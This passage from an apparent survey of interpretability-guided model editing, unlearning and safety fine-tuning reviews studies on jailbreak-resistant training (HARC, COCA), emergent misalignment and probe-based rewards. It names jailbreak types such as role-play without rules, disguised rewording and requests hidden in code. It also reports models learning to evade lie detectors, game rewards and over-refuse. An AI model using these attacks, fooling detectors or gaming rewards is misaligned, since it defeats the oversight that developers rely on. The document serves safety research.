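| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave in the corrupted run |
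| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when the name is corrupted by noise |

They tried each with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most with fact forcing, which copies the conditions of causal tracing and has little practical use. Fact erasure is probably the most relevant problem for safety, since developers would like to remove dangerous knowledge, but tracing was no real help with it.

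To explain why an edit can work at a layer where tracing doesn't find the fact, Hase and colleagues point out that information builds up over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. They find this somewhat puzzling, because swapping whole layers usually damages a model badly. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. If so, ROME never depended on finding the exact layer that stored a fact.

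The other reason is that tracing measures where hidden states carry a fact while the model reads a prompt, whereas editing requires knowing where a change would have the best effect. Tracing was still somewhat useful because it drew attention to feed-forward steps and to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues limit their conclusion to short English statements and to models of up to 6 billion parameters.

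### A successful edit at a random place

Researchers often locate a concept, edit the model there, see the behaviour change as expected, and conclude that the location was right. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how this inference can fail, using an earlier method for making a model more truthful. The method trains a probe on the output of each of Alpaca 7B's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones, picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and adds the difference in means between true and false answers to their outputs.

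Wang and Veitch compared the 16 chosen heads with 16 random sets of the same size. The chosen heads did far better, which at first suggested that the location was important. However, the method uses the same hidden states to choose the heads and to compute what to add to them. A head with a poor probe therefore also gets a noisy direction, so the comparison was partly between good edits at the chosen heads and bad edits at the random ones.

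To remove this advantage, they trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. They trained only a steering vector for those heads and a rule for how strongly to apply it, to make true answers more probable than false ones. The trained edit at the 16 chosen heads was about as good as fine-tuning all the heads, but an edit trained at random heads was often just as good.

Editing sixteen heads might leave training too much freedom, so they repeated the test with single heads. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads matched the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is typical, roughly 200 of the model's heads would work as well. This is probably because every head adds its output to the same residual stream, so training can find a useful change at many different heads. It makes no sense to say that truthfulness is located in each of them.

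The study covers one concept in one fairly old model, and the chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Locating them also helped with the simpler method, which adds a difference in means without further training. But once the researchers trained the edit properly, the location hardly mattered, and a developer who can locate a concept usually has the resources to train an edit.

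### Choosing components by what they do

The best evidence that location can matter comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024). They agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, and found that edits guided by it were often no better than updating the whole model. They suspected that such methods favour components that pass an answer to the output over those that look it up. If an edit blocks one route to the output, the fact remains in the hidden states and may reach the output by another.

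Guo and colleagues tested this by changing which sport a model associates with an athlete. Early feed-forward steps add the sport to the hidden state at the athlete's name, and other components later extract it and turn it into an answer. To find the early stage, the researchers trained probes for the sport at every layer. They used the results directly to decide where to edit, choosing the layers where accuracy rose sharply rather than those where it was highest.

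They then fine-tuned only the chosen components, training them to produce the new answer, keep the correct answers for other athletes, and predict general text normally. They compared this with fine-tuning the components found by causal tracing, random components, and the whole model. Most of the located and random edits had the same number of adjustable weights. The results are averages over two Gemma models and one Llama model, with 16 or 64 athletes changed.

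All the edits could change the answer to the training prompt, but they differed on harder tests. When the researchers asked for the sport in a multiple-choice question, the models edited at the lookup stage gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than the others. The researchers also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the changed athletes and tested it on the other half. This brought back up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts in models whose edits were guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% in models edited at the lookup stage.

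Probes still found the original sport almost perfectly in the early layers of models edited using causal tracing, but much less often after edits at the lookup stage. This third result is weaker evidence for the method than the multiple-choice and retraining results, because the researchers had also used probes to choose the layers.

The two findings about location are compatible. Hase and colleagues measured how well an edit rewrites a fact, which can be done at almost any layer, while Guo and colleagues tested whether the old fact stays gone, which seems to depend on whether the edit reaches the components that supply it. The advantage of editing those components was small when Guo and colleagues changed every athlete in a sport at once. On a set of more varied facts, retraining restored none of the old facts whichever components they had edited, so that test couldn't separate the methods.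 They also cite work by Hong and colleagues, who targeted the feed-forward steps that held leftover knowledge and still found no practical way to remove it.

### Edits meant to make a model safer

To compute its key, ROME needs a clear subject, such as the athlete in an association between an athlete and a sport. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) points out that toxic replies have no such subject, so ROME can't be applied to them directly. The paper's method, DINM, compares the hidden states that unsafe and safe texts produce, picks a location where they differ, and adjusts the weights there in a few training steps. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a single example is enough for this.

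DINM's developers say such edits could permanently erase toxic regions, whereas ordinary fine-tuning and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies, may only suppress them. *Mechanistic Unlearning* cites similar evidence from a 2024 study of preference training by Andrew Lee, Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues. After training, the model no longer wrote toxic text, but it still had its representations of toxicity, though nothing activated them. Lee and colleagues see this as one reason jailbreaks work.

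The evidence that preference training leaves toxic components in place seems stronger than the evidence that DINM erases them. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) describes DINM's aim more modestly, as suppressing toxic output while limiting interference with other behaviour. Even if toxicity drops after an edit at one layer, Wang and Veitch would expect a well-trained edit at many other layers to have the same effect. To support the erasure claim, researchers would need to make the same edit at other layers and check how much comes back after retraining, as Guo and colleagues did.

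Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, edit weights to strengthen a behaviour. They take 50 harmful and 50 harmless instructions, compute the difference in means at one layer, and scale it to length 1, which gives a safety direction ŝ. They then change every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W + αŝw̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength of the edit. The method, rank-one safety injection, finds a direction but doesn't single out particular layers, since it edits all of them.

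Refusals of harmful instructions rose in all nine tested models that already had safety training. The table shows percentages for four of them. The jailbreak column gives the share of attacks that succeeded on the harmful part of the WildJailbreak benchmark.

| Model | Harmful instructions refused | Harmless instructions answered | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 89.4 → 44.6 |
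| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 99.2 → 95.9 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.0 | 90.7 → 36.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 91.8 → 58.8 |

Scores on general benchmarks mostly changed by a point or two, which is good for an edit that needs no training. But the smallest Qwen model went from refusing about 7 of 512 harmless instructions to refusing 44. Those instructions came from Alpaca, where few requests resemble harmful ones. Harmless questions about poisons or weapons would be a harder test of over-refusal.

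The formula gives some reason to expect trouble there. For an input x, the edit adds α(w̄ᵀx)ŝ, where w̄ᵀx is the average of the numbers in Wx, the matrix's original output. If that average is 0.1, the edit pushes the hidden state by 0.1α along ŝ, and if it is −0.1, the push goes the other way. The push doesn't depend directly on whether the request is harmful. The edit probably works because it mostly pushes towards refusal, and harmful requests are already close to the point where the model refuses. Harmless requests on sensitive topics may be close to that point too.

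It is also doubtful that ŝ represents harmfulness. Abu Shairah and colleagues typically measure it at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states group by whether the model is about to refuse. The edit may therefore make models more likely to refuse without making them better at recognising harm, which would do little to help a triage model that overlooks a heart attack.

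The five tests of a repair give a mixed picture for the three edits with the most detailed results:

| Test | ROME | Fine-tuning at the lookup stage | Rank-one safety injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects failures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preserves what worked | Mostly, but similar subjects are at risk | Yes, with slightly fewer side effects than other edits | Mostly, with more over-refusal in small models |
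| Works on new inputs | Yes, on reworded prompts | Yes, including multiple-choice questions | Partly, as many jailbreaks still succeed |
| Survives further training | Unclear | Partly, as about 20% of the facts return | Unclear |
| People can explain and predict it | Doubtful, as tracing doesn't predict success | Yes, the researchers predicted its advantage | Partly, as the direction's meaning is uncertain |

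### Removed or only hidden

When knowledge is dangerous, it isn't enough for a model to stop giving the answer. Unlearning methods train a model to lose particular knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, while keeping the rest. Developers of these methods usually test the model with multiple-choice questions and treat a score close to random guessing as success.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, compared individual neurons in publicly available models before and after unlearning. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so researchers can study both what activates it and what it contributes. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

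A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the detailed counts. The test had 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, and some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. But based on the probabilities they assigned to the answers, 14 of 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. The other nine may have lost the knowledge, or this measure may have missed it.

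Microsoft researchers reached a similar conclusion in the same month. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, report that a model can seem to have forgotten something on standard tests when different questions show that it hasn't. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that supposedly forgotten facts came back in up to 84.3% of tests.

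Hiding knowledge still offers some protection, because a casual user won't get the answer. It offers less if the developer releases the weights, since anyone can then retrain the model. Safety training can also survive in a hidden form. Abu Shairah and colleagues restored refusals in models that developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety, so the fine-tuning had evidently left a usable safety direction in place.

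Reading neurons to diagnose a model may be more useful than deleting them. Shone and Dunlap had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 58 models with hidden behaviours, three times each. 凤凰网 reports that it identified the behaviour in 40% of audits when it saw only outputs, in 61% when it could also steer along the main direction that fine-tuning had changed, and in 75% when it could read neurons as well. Another copy of Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answers against the true behaviours.

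Deleting a fact is harder because a fact is rarely stored in one place. The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. 凤凰网 gives a range of 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of 18 facts. Those neurons also help recall other facts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, so switching it off to remove the fact about the tool could damage the one about the Gospel. A model that loses a fact may also still give an answer. When the researchers suppressed the neurons that recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez.

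A developer can avoid some of this by deciding where knowledge goes before the model learns it, so nobody has to find it afterwards. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a July 2026 study in which researchers used a method called GRAM to isolate knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses in separate modules during training, so that a developer could switch those modules off. Anthropic hasn't tried GRAM on its largest models or applied it to any Claude model, and has so far measured its effect only on text prediction, not on real tasks. It also warns that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

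## Fine-tuning guided by located concepts

A weight edit changes a model's weights by a formula, while fine-tuning searches for weights that best meet a goal, expressed as a loss. In ordinary safety fine-tuning, the loss depends only on the model's text, which should be a refusal after a harmful request. Researchers who have located a concept can add a goal for the hidden states, or use a readout of the concept to score the model's replies.

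### Harm without refusal

*HARC* is the fullest attempt so far to turn a diagnosis into a repair. Its developers, from Tsinghua University and Microsoft, started from the finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and asked what happens to the two signals during a successful jailbreak. They computed both directions as differences in means from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, three kinds of attack left different traces:

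| What the attack does | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to play a character without rules | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewords the request to look innocent | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Hides the request in programming code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weaker |

For the last column, the researchers needed directions for text the model was writing, so they averaged hidden states over the first 32 tokens of each reply. They subtracted the averages for harmless replies from those for harmful ones to get a harmfulness direction, and the averages for harmful replies from those for refusals to get a refusal direction. Llama normally refuses, so they removed its refusal direction to get the harmful replies.

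The researchers conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it, even when it missed the harm in the request, but too late to change the reply. The measurements support a weaker claim, because harmful text will naturally score high along a direction computed from harmful text, whether or not the model uses that information. The researchers also measured the signal for each kind of attack at the token where it peaked, which makes the signals look stronger. In the reworded requests, the refusal signal was present but the model complied anyway, so a high score along that direction in that layer evidently isn't enough to produce a refusal.

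### Training both signals to rise together

The repair fine-tunes the model with LoRA so that both signals are high on harmful prompts. For each harmful prompt, part of the loss is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the hidden state at the end of the instruction, p_ref is the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and m is 0.5. If a harmful prompt scores 0.6 for harmfulness and 0.1 for refusal, the loss is 0 + 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal. For a harmless prompt, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes both signals down to zero. The same rules apply to the two signals in the reply.

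Two more terms don't involve any located concept. One trains the model to refuse harmful requests. The other, which carries ten times the weight, penalises changes in the model's next-token probabilities on harmless requests.

The researchers apply the loss in the layers where the harmfulness and refusal directions clearly differ but each still resembles its counterpart in the reply. In Llama, these are layers 25 to 28. Fine-tuning moves the hidden states, so the directions gradually go out of date. Every 200 steps, the researchers compute new directions and blend them with the old ones, giving the new ones a weight of 30%.

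They call this coupling, but the formula only adds a penalty for low harmfulness to a penalty for low refusal. A model could reduce both penalties without making its refusals depend on its recognition of harm. The two directions did become more similar in the trained layers, but that would happen in any model that raises both signals on the same prompts.

### How much the located directions contribute

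The results on Llama 3.1 8B are good. The attack score is an average across four kinds of jailbreak, and over-refusal is the share of safe XSTest questions that the model refused.

| Method | Attack score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 0.430 | 0.109 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 0.157 | 0.239 |
| Preference training | 0.067 | 0.488 |
| Circuit breakers, which redirect the hidden states of harmful requests | 0.120 | 0.113 |
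| HARC | 0.092 | 0.035 |
| HARC, then preference training | 0.015 | 0.100 |

The first number, which the researchers call an attack success rate, is an average grade rescaled to run from 0 to 1. GPT-4o grades each reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), so the number isn't the share of attacks that succeed. A score of 0.092 corresponds to an average grade of 1.37. This could mean that about 9% of replies complied fully and the rest were refusals. It could also mean that 37% got a grade of 2 and the rest were refusals, which would be much less worrying.

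HARC beats ordinary fine-tuning on both measures and leaves average performance on general benchmarks unchanged. But ordinary fine-tuning lacked the term that preserves behaviour on harmless requests, so the comparison doesn't show what the located directions add. An ablation in the appendix does, using three of the four kinds of attack:

| Terms in the loss | Llama, attack score | Llama, over-refusal | Qwen 2.5 7B, attack score | Qwen 2.5 7B, over-refusal |
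|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write refusals | 0.180 | 0.239 | 0.312 | 0.339 |
| Also preserve harmless behaviour | 0.233 | 0.065 | 0.400 | 0.096 |
| Also raise both signals in the prompt | 0.120 | 0.039 | 0.147 | 0.057 |
| Also raise both signals in the reply | 0.120 | 0.035 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

Most of the reduction in over-refusal comes from the preserving term, which doesn't require reading hidden states. On Llama, the located directions lower over-refusal only from 0.065 to 0.035, or by seven or eight of 250 questions. They mainly improve resistance to attacks, cutting the attack score by about half in both models. Training on the signals in the reply adds little to this resistance and makes Qwen's attack score slightly worse.

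It is unclear whether these particular directions matter, because the researchers didn't test random ones. Any loss that pushes harmful and harmless prompts apart inside the model provides more training signal than refusal text alone, and two random directions might work just as well. Wang and Veitch's success with edits at random attention heads makes that a serious possibility.

### A weak spot that the diagnosis predicted

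The better evidence for the diagnosis is where the repair fails. HARC lowered Llama's scores on the other three kinds of attack by 87% to 98%, but the score for requests hidden in code fell only from 0.350 to 0.290. The hidden states had suggested this weakness, because strengthening the response to harm should achieve little if a request doesn't register as harmful. The attack scores before the repair had not suggested it, since two other kinds of attack worked better on the unaltered model.

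The researchers' explanation of this failure is less convincing. They write that the training signal fades when a hidden state has almost no component along a direction. But the loss depends on cosine similarity, which is most sensitive to small changes when the two vectors are perpendicular. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained no requests of this kind. They look like harmless requests to the model, and HARC trains it to keep its handling of those unchanged. Ordinary methods can help with these requests, since adding preference training lowered Llama's score on them to 0.060.

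In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, HARC reduced the score for requests hidden in code from 0.688 to 0.242. But over-refusal, which was low in the small models, increased in the larger ones. On XSTest, it rose from 0.048 to 0.065 in Llama 70B and from 0.004 to 0.035 in Qwen 2.5 72B. On a second benchmark, CoCoNot, it rose from 0.027 to 0.148 in the Qwen model.

The repair is also easy to undo. When the researchers fine-tuned the repaired Llama 8B on harmful examples, about 160 were enough to restore its original behaviour, much as with ordinary safety fine-tuning. Circuit breakers kept some of their effect until about 400 examples. The researchers suspect that HARC is fragile because it changes only a small part of the hidden state, which leaves an attacker little to reverse. They think this is also why it has few side effects. The fragility matters mainly for models with published weights. Nobody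 has tested whether harmless fine-tuning, such as a hospital might do, would also weaken the repair.

### Can training remove a harmful concept cleanly?

HARC strengthens the model's response to harm. Another approach erases harmful concepts from the hidden states so that the model can't act on them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, examine when this is possible without damaging everything else.

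They treat erasure as a function r that turns each hidden state h into a new one. If z is the label "harmful" or "harmless", the output r(h) should carry no information about z, and r should change h as little as possible. In the linear setting, r(h) = Ph + b, and the condition is

P · Cov(h, z) = 0

Cov(h, z) measures how each number in the hidden state varies with the label. LEACE provides the matrix P that satisfies this equation with the least change to the hidden states, so a concept can be cleanly erased as far as linear classifiers can detect.

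Yang and colleagues state an impossibility theorem for the general case. According to the theorem, if r(h) is completely independent of z, so that even a non-linear classifier can't recover the harm label, then r must either be constant or distort the hidden states more than replacing them all with their average would.

The theorem is too strong as stated, because an eraser that isn't constant can do less damage than replacing every hidden state with the average. In the imaginary model from earlier, two numbers, each 1 or −1, stand for the patient's age and the dose, and a dose is dangerous if they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, setting the second number to zero erases the danger completely, because the patient's age alone doesn't help predict whether the dose is dangerous. The average squared change is then 1, compared with 2 for replacing every hidden state with the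 average, (0, 0).

The error in the proof is the assumption that if r(h) is independent of the label, it must be the same for every input with that label. In the example, dangerous cases still differ after the erasure because some involve adults and others involve children.

The example does support a weaker version of the claim. Erasing the danger also erased the dose, which the model needs for many harmless purposes. When a harmful concept is a combination of useful ones, removing it completely also removes some, but not all, of what is useful.

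Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, treat non-linear erasure as this kind of trade-off. They train a non-linear probe for the concept and find the direction that would lower the probe's score for each hidden state. They keep only the part of this direction along which similar, naturally occurring hidden states also vary, and move the state a small step along it. They repeat this many times, training a new probe every eight rounds to detect what remains of the concept. Across 119 tests on text and images, including 13 language models, their best version removed more of the target concept than earlier methods did under the same limit on damage to other concepts. These tests measure what a probe can still read, so they don't show whether a model would behave more safely.

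### Writing the concept down first

In *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* (ICML 2026), Yang and colleagues propose changing the training data instead of looking for a better eraser. Their method, COCA, uses GPT-4o to rewrite each training reply into steps. The steps are to reason about the request, list the concepts involved, check whether any are unsafe, and then refuse or answer. For a question about evading the police, the list might read "evading law enforcement, illegal activities".

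The idea is that training a model to name unsafe concepts will also gather them along a simple direction, where linear methods can act on them. The researchers trained models on 10,000 harmful and 60,000 helpful instructions with two methods that change hidden states directly. One, LoFiT, trains small vectors and adds them to the outputs of attention heads. With the rewritten data, the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak after LoFiT fell from 44.9% to 10.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 40.0% to 16.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Maths and coding scores hardly changed, and over-refusal in Qwen fell from 32.8% to 21.2%.

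These other scores matter because a method can lower the jailbreak rate while damaging the model. With circuit breakers, only 7.8% of jailbreaks succeeded on the same Llama model, but Yang and colleagues found that 39% of the model's replies to one set of 2,000 harmful prompts were garbled.

COCA clearly works, but the evidence that it works by simplifying the hidden states is weak. It consists mainly of plots in which harmful and harmless prompts look better separated in a middle layer. A supporting derivation assumes that hidden states vary about equally in every direction, an assumption that Reblitz-Richardson's measurements contradict.

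Written reasoning may explain most of the gain. When the researchers used LoFiT with another dataset that teaches models to reason about safety, jailbreaks succeeded 17.1% of the time in Llama and 18.6% in Qwen. The Qwen figure is close to COCA's. Naming the specific concept also seems to help, since jailbreaks succeeded more often when the researchers replaced each concept with a fixed phrase such as "violation of ethical guidelines". However, they did not test ordinary fine-tuning on the rewritten data. If that worked equally well, acting on the hidden states would be unnecessary.

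### Bad training that spreads

Fine-tuning can also cause failures. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers, and the model began to give malicious replies to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. This effect is a good test for interpretability because it seems unrelated to its cause.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, investigated it at OpenAI. They found that bad advice about health, law or car repair had the same effect as insecure code. To see what the training had changed inside GPT-4o, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features:

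1. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after the bad fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most.
2. They steered the original model along each feature and looked for those that made it misaligned without making it incoherent.
3. They checked that steering the misaligned models the opposite way made them behave better.
4. They read the texts that activated the ten strongest features most.

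The strongest feature responded to the speech of morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the toxic persona. Several others responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. These features suggest how the misalignment spreads. GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens a malicious character because that character makes such advice more likely, and the character's other habits then become more likely too.

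Locating the feature made detection easier. Its rise perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The rise was already visible when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the ordinary misalignment test still showed 0%. That test first detected a problem at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The researchers had the advantage of knowing which behaviour to look for, but even when they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were among the top 100.

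The recommended repair, fine-tuning the misaligned model on secure code, doesn't use the feature. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of the model's replies were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%, but that model still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The second repair apparently stopped the misalignment from spreading without fully removing the original fault.

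Other work found effective repairs that don't require locating a concept in the model. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that training on aligned data can reverse narrow misalignment, even if that data doesn't match the data that caused the misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that developers can often avoid misalignment by stopping training earlier. This worked for insecure code, where the model learned the task before the misalignment spread, but failed for bad medical advice, where both happened at the same time.

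### Does one direction fit every case?

A located direction would be more useful if it worked on any misaligned model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering aligned models along a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering misaligned models the other way brought them almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found stories about villains and domination, which fits OpenAI's explanation.

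Directions can also remain useful after harmful fine-tuning. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised Llama 3.3 70B's misalignment rate from 0% to 40.7%. Steering along an honesty direction computed before that fine-tuning reduced the rate to 20.8% at best. On a test of honesty, the misaligned model scored up to 79.4% with steering, compared with 56.3% for the original model without it.

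*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a case where a misalignment direction failed to transfer between models, although earlier work had found that directions from different datasets were very similar, mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8. The researchers took a direction from a version of OLMo 3.1 32B trained on insecure code and removed it from a version trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose significantly from 4.48%, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. A developer therefore can't assume that a direction from one incident will repair a model after another, even if the base model is the same.

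### Protecting a concept during training

Instead of repairing the model afterwards, a developer can try to stop fine-tuning from strengthening the malicious persona in the first place. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, and some that sound alike have opposite effects. Suppose that fitting some bad data requires a score of 3 along the persona direction:

| During training, researchers | Score the weights learn to supply | Score once the intervention ends |
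|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 3 | 3 |
| add 3 | 0 | 0 |
| remove the component along the direction | No reason to change, since any score becomes 0 | About 0 |
| subtract 3 | 6 | 6 |

Anthropic's persona vectors, published in 2025, use the method in the second row. The model is steered towards evil during training so that the weights don't have to learn a persona the steering already supplies. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested this independently and found that it reduced emergent misalignment by about 95% on average without harming performance on harmless tasks, but that its effect in reinforcement learning was catastrophic. Mixing carefully chosen safety examples into the training data, which requires no located concept, also reduced misalignment by about 95%, and the researchers consider it the best method overall.

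Removal corresponds to concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a persona direction throughout LoRA-style fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model still learned the narrow coding skill. Removing a random direction lowered it only to 4.4%, so the choice of direction mattered here. In full fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model, removing the persona direction lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%.

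The same source confirms the danger in the last row. Steering away from the persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, while steering by the same amount in a random direction lowered it. A developer who located the right concept but suppressed it in the intuitive way would have made the model more misaligned.

Removal doesn't always have a large effect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applied it to a different problem, the traces of a training topic that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's hidden states, and weakened them only modestly.

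Longer training can also defeat this kind of protection. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises changes in a set of located features while the model learns its new task. This suppressed emergent misalignment well during a single pass through the data, but the misalignment gradually returned with further training, even under a strong penalty. The features may have changed meaning after so much training, or the set may have been incomplete, so that the model could become misaligned along directions the penalty didn't cover. Recomputing the features at intervals, as HARC does with its directions, might help in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

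### Rewarding a model by its readout

Some goals are hard to write down as correct replies. In a long biography with sixty factual claims, for example, someone has to check each one. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, let probes do much of this work. At the interpretability company Goodfire, they trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims, in a loop that works as follows:

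1. Gemma writes a long answer. One probe marks the factual claims, and another estimates the chance that each is false.
2. For each suspicious claim, Gemma decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes the new text.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. These scores, multiplied by grades for readability and relevance, give the reward.
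4. Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded changes more likely.

The probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. Using Gemini for all the rewards would have cost about $344,000 for 300 training steps, compared with about $3,800 for the probes. Selecting the best of 256 proposed changes with the probes gave the right choice almost 15 percentage points more often than having Gemma grade its own text.

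False claims fell by 58%, but the trained model writing on its own accounts for only 10 points of that reduction. Another 35 points come from inserting corrections into the answer as the model writes, which makes the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 come from the corrections themselves. The full system also generates 32 versions of each change and uses the probes to pick one. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the original Gemma reduced false claims by about 31% without any reinforcement learning, so much of the benefit comes from using the probes while the model runs.

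The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer on its own, compared with 63.6 before training, so the improvement doesn't come from saying less. Most benchmark scores stayed the same, although general knowledge fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so the system could have learned some of Gemini's mistakes without lowering its score. The researchers checked for this with manual audits.

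### When training spoils the readout

Rewarding a model for a good probe score can make it more truthful, but the model can also learn to get the same score without becoming more truthful. It might change its hidden states so that the probe no longer detects false claims, or find wording that the probe misclassifies.

Prasad and colleagues block the first route by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy reads what the model in training writes, so that model can influence the score only through its text. The grades for readability and relevance make it harder to get a high reward with strange wording.

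A detector's average accuracy doesn't show whether honesty will be rewarded more than lying. Suppose an honest reply gets a reward of 0.5, an undetected lie gets 1 and a detected lie gets −1. If the detector catches a share d of lies, the average reward for a lie is 1 − 2d. At d = 0.8 that is −0.6, which is worse than the reward for honesty. But if the detector catches only 10% of one type of lie, the average reward for that type is 0.8. Reinforcement learning samples many replies and makes the highly rewarded ones more likely, so it may well find that type even if it was rare at first.

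*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that training with a lie detector can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector. The researchers also examined their detector closely on one example. Its score depended mainly on whether a reply was true, but partly on irrelevant cues, and they wrote a reply by hand that exploited those cues. Training could find such replies automatically. Using a frozen copy of the model would not prevent this, because the weakness is in how the detector scores the text.

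In Goodfire's experiment, the probes still worked after training. On the trained model's own hidden states, the reward probes selected good corrections about as often as on the frozen copy's. The probes that look for false claims, which never supplied a reward, also continued to work on the trained model. At a fixed threshold, 85% of their alarms were correct and they caught 56% of false claims. Prasad and colleagues conclude that it was easier for Gemma to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probes, but they trained it for only 360 steps and acknowledge that more optimisation could change this.
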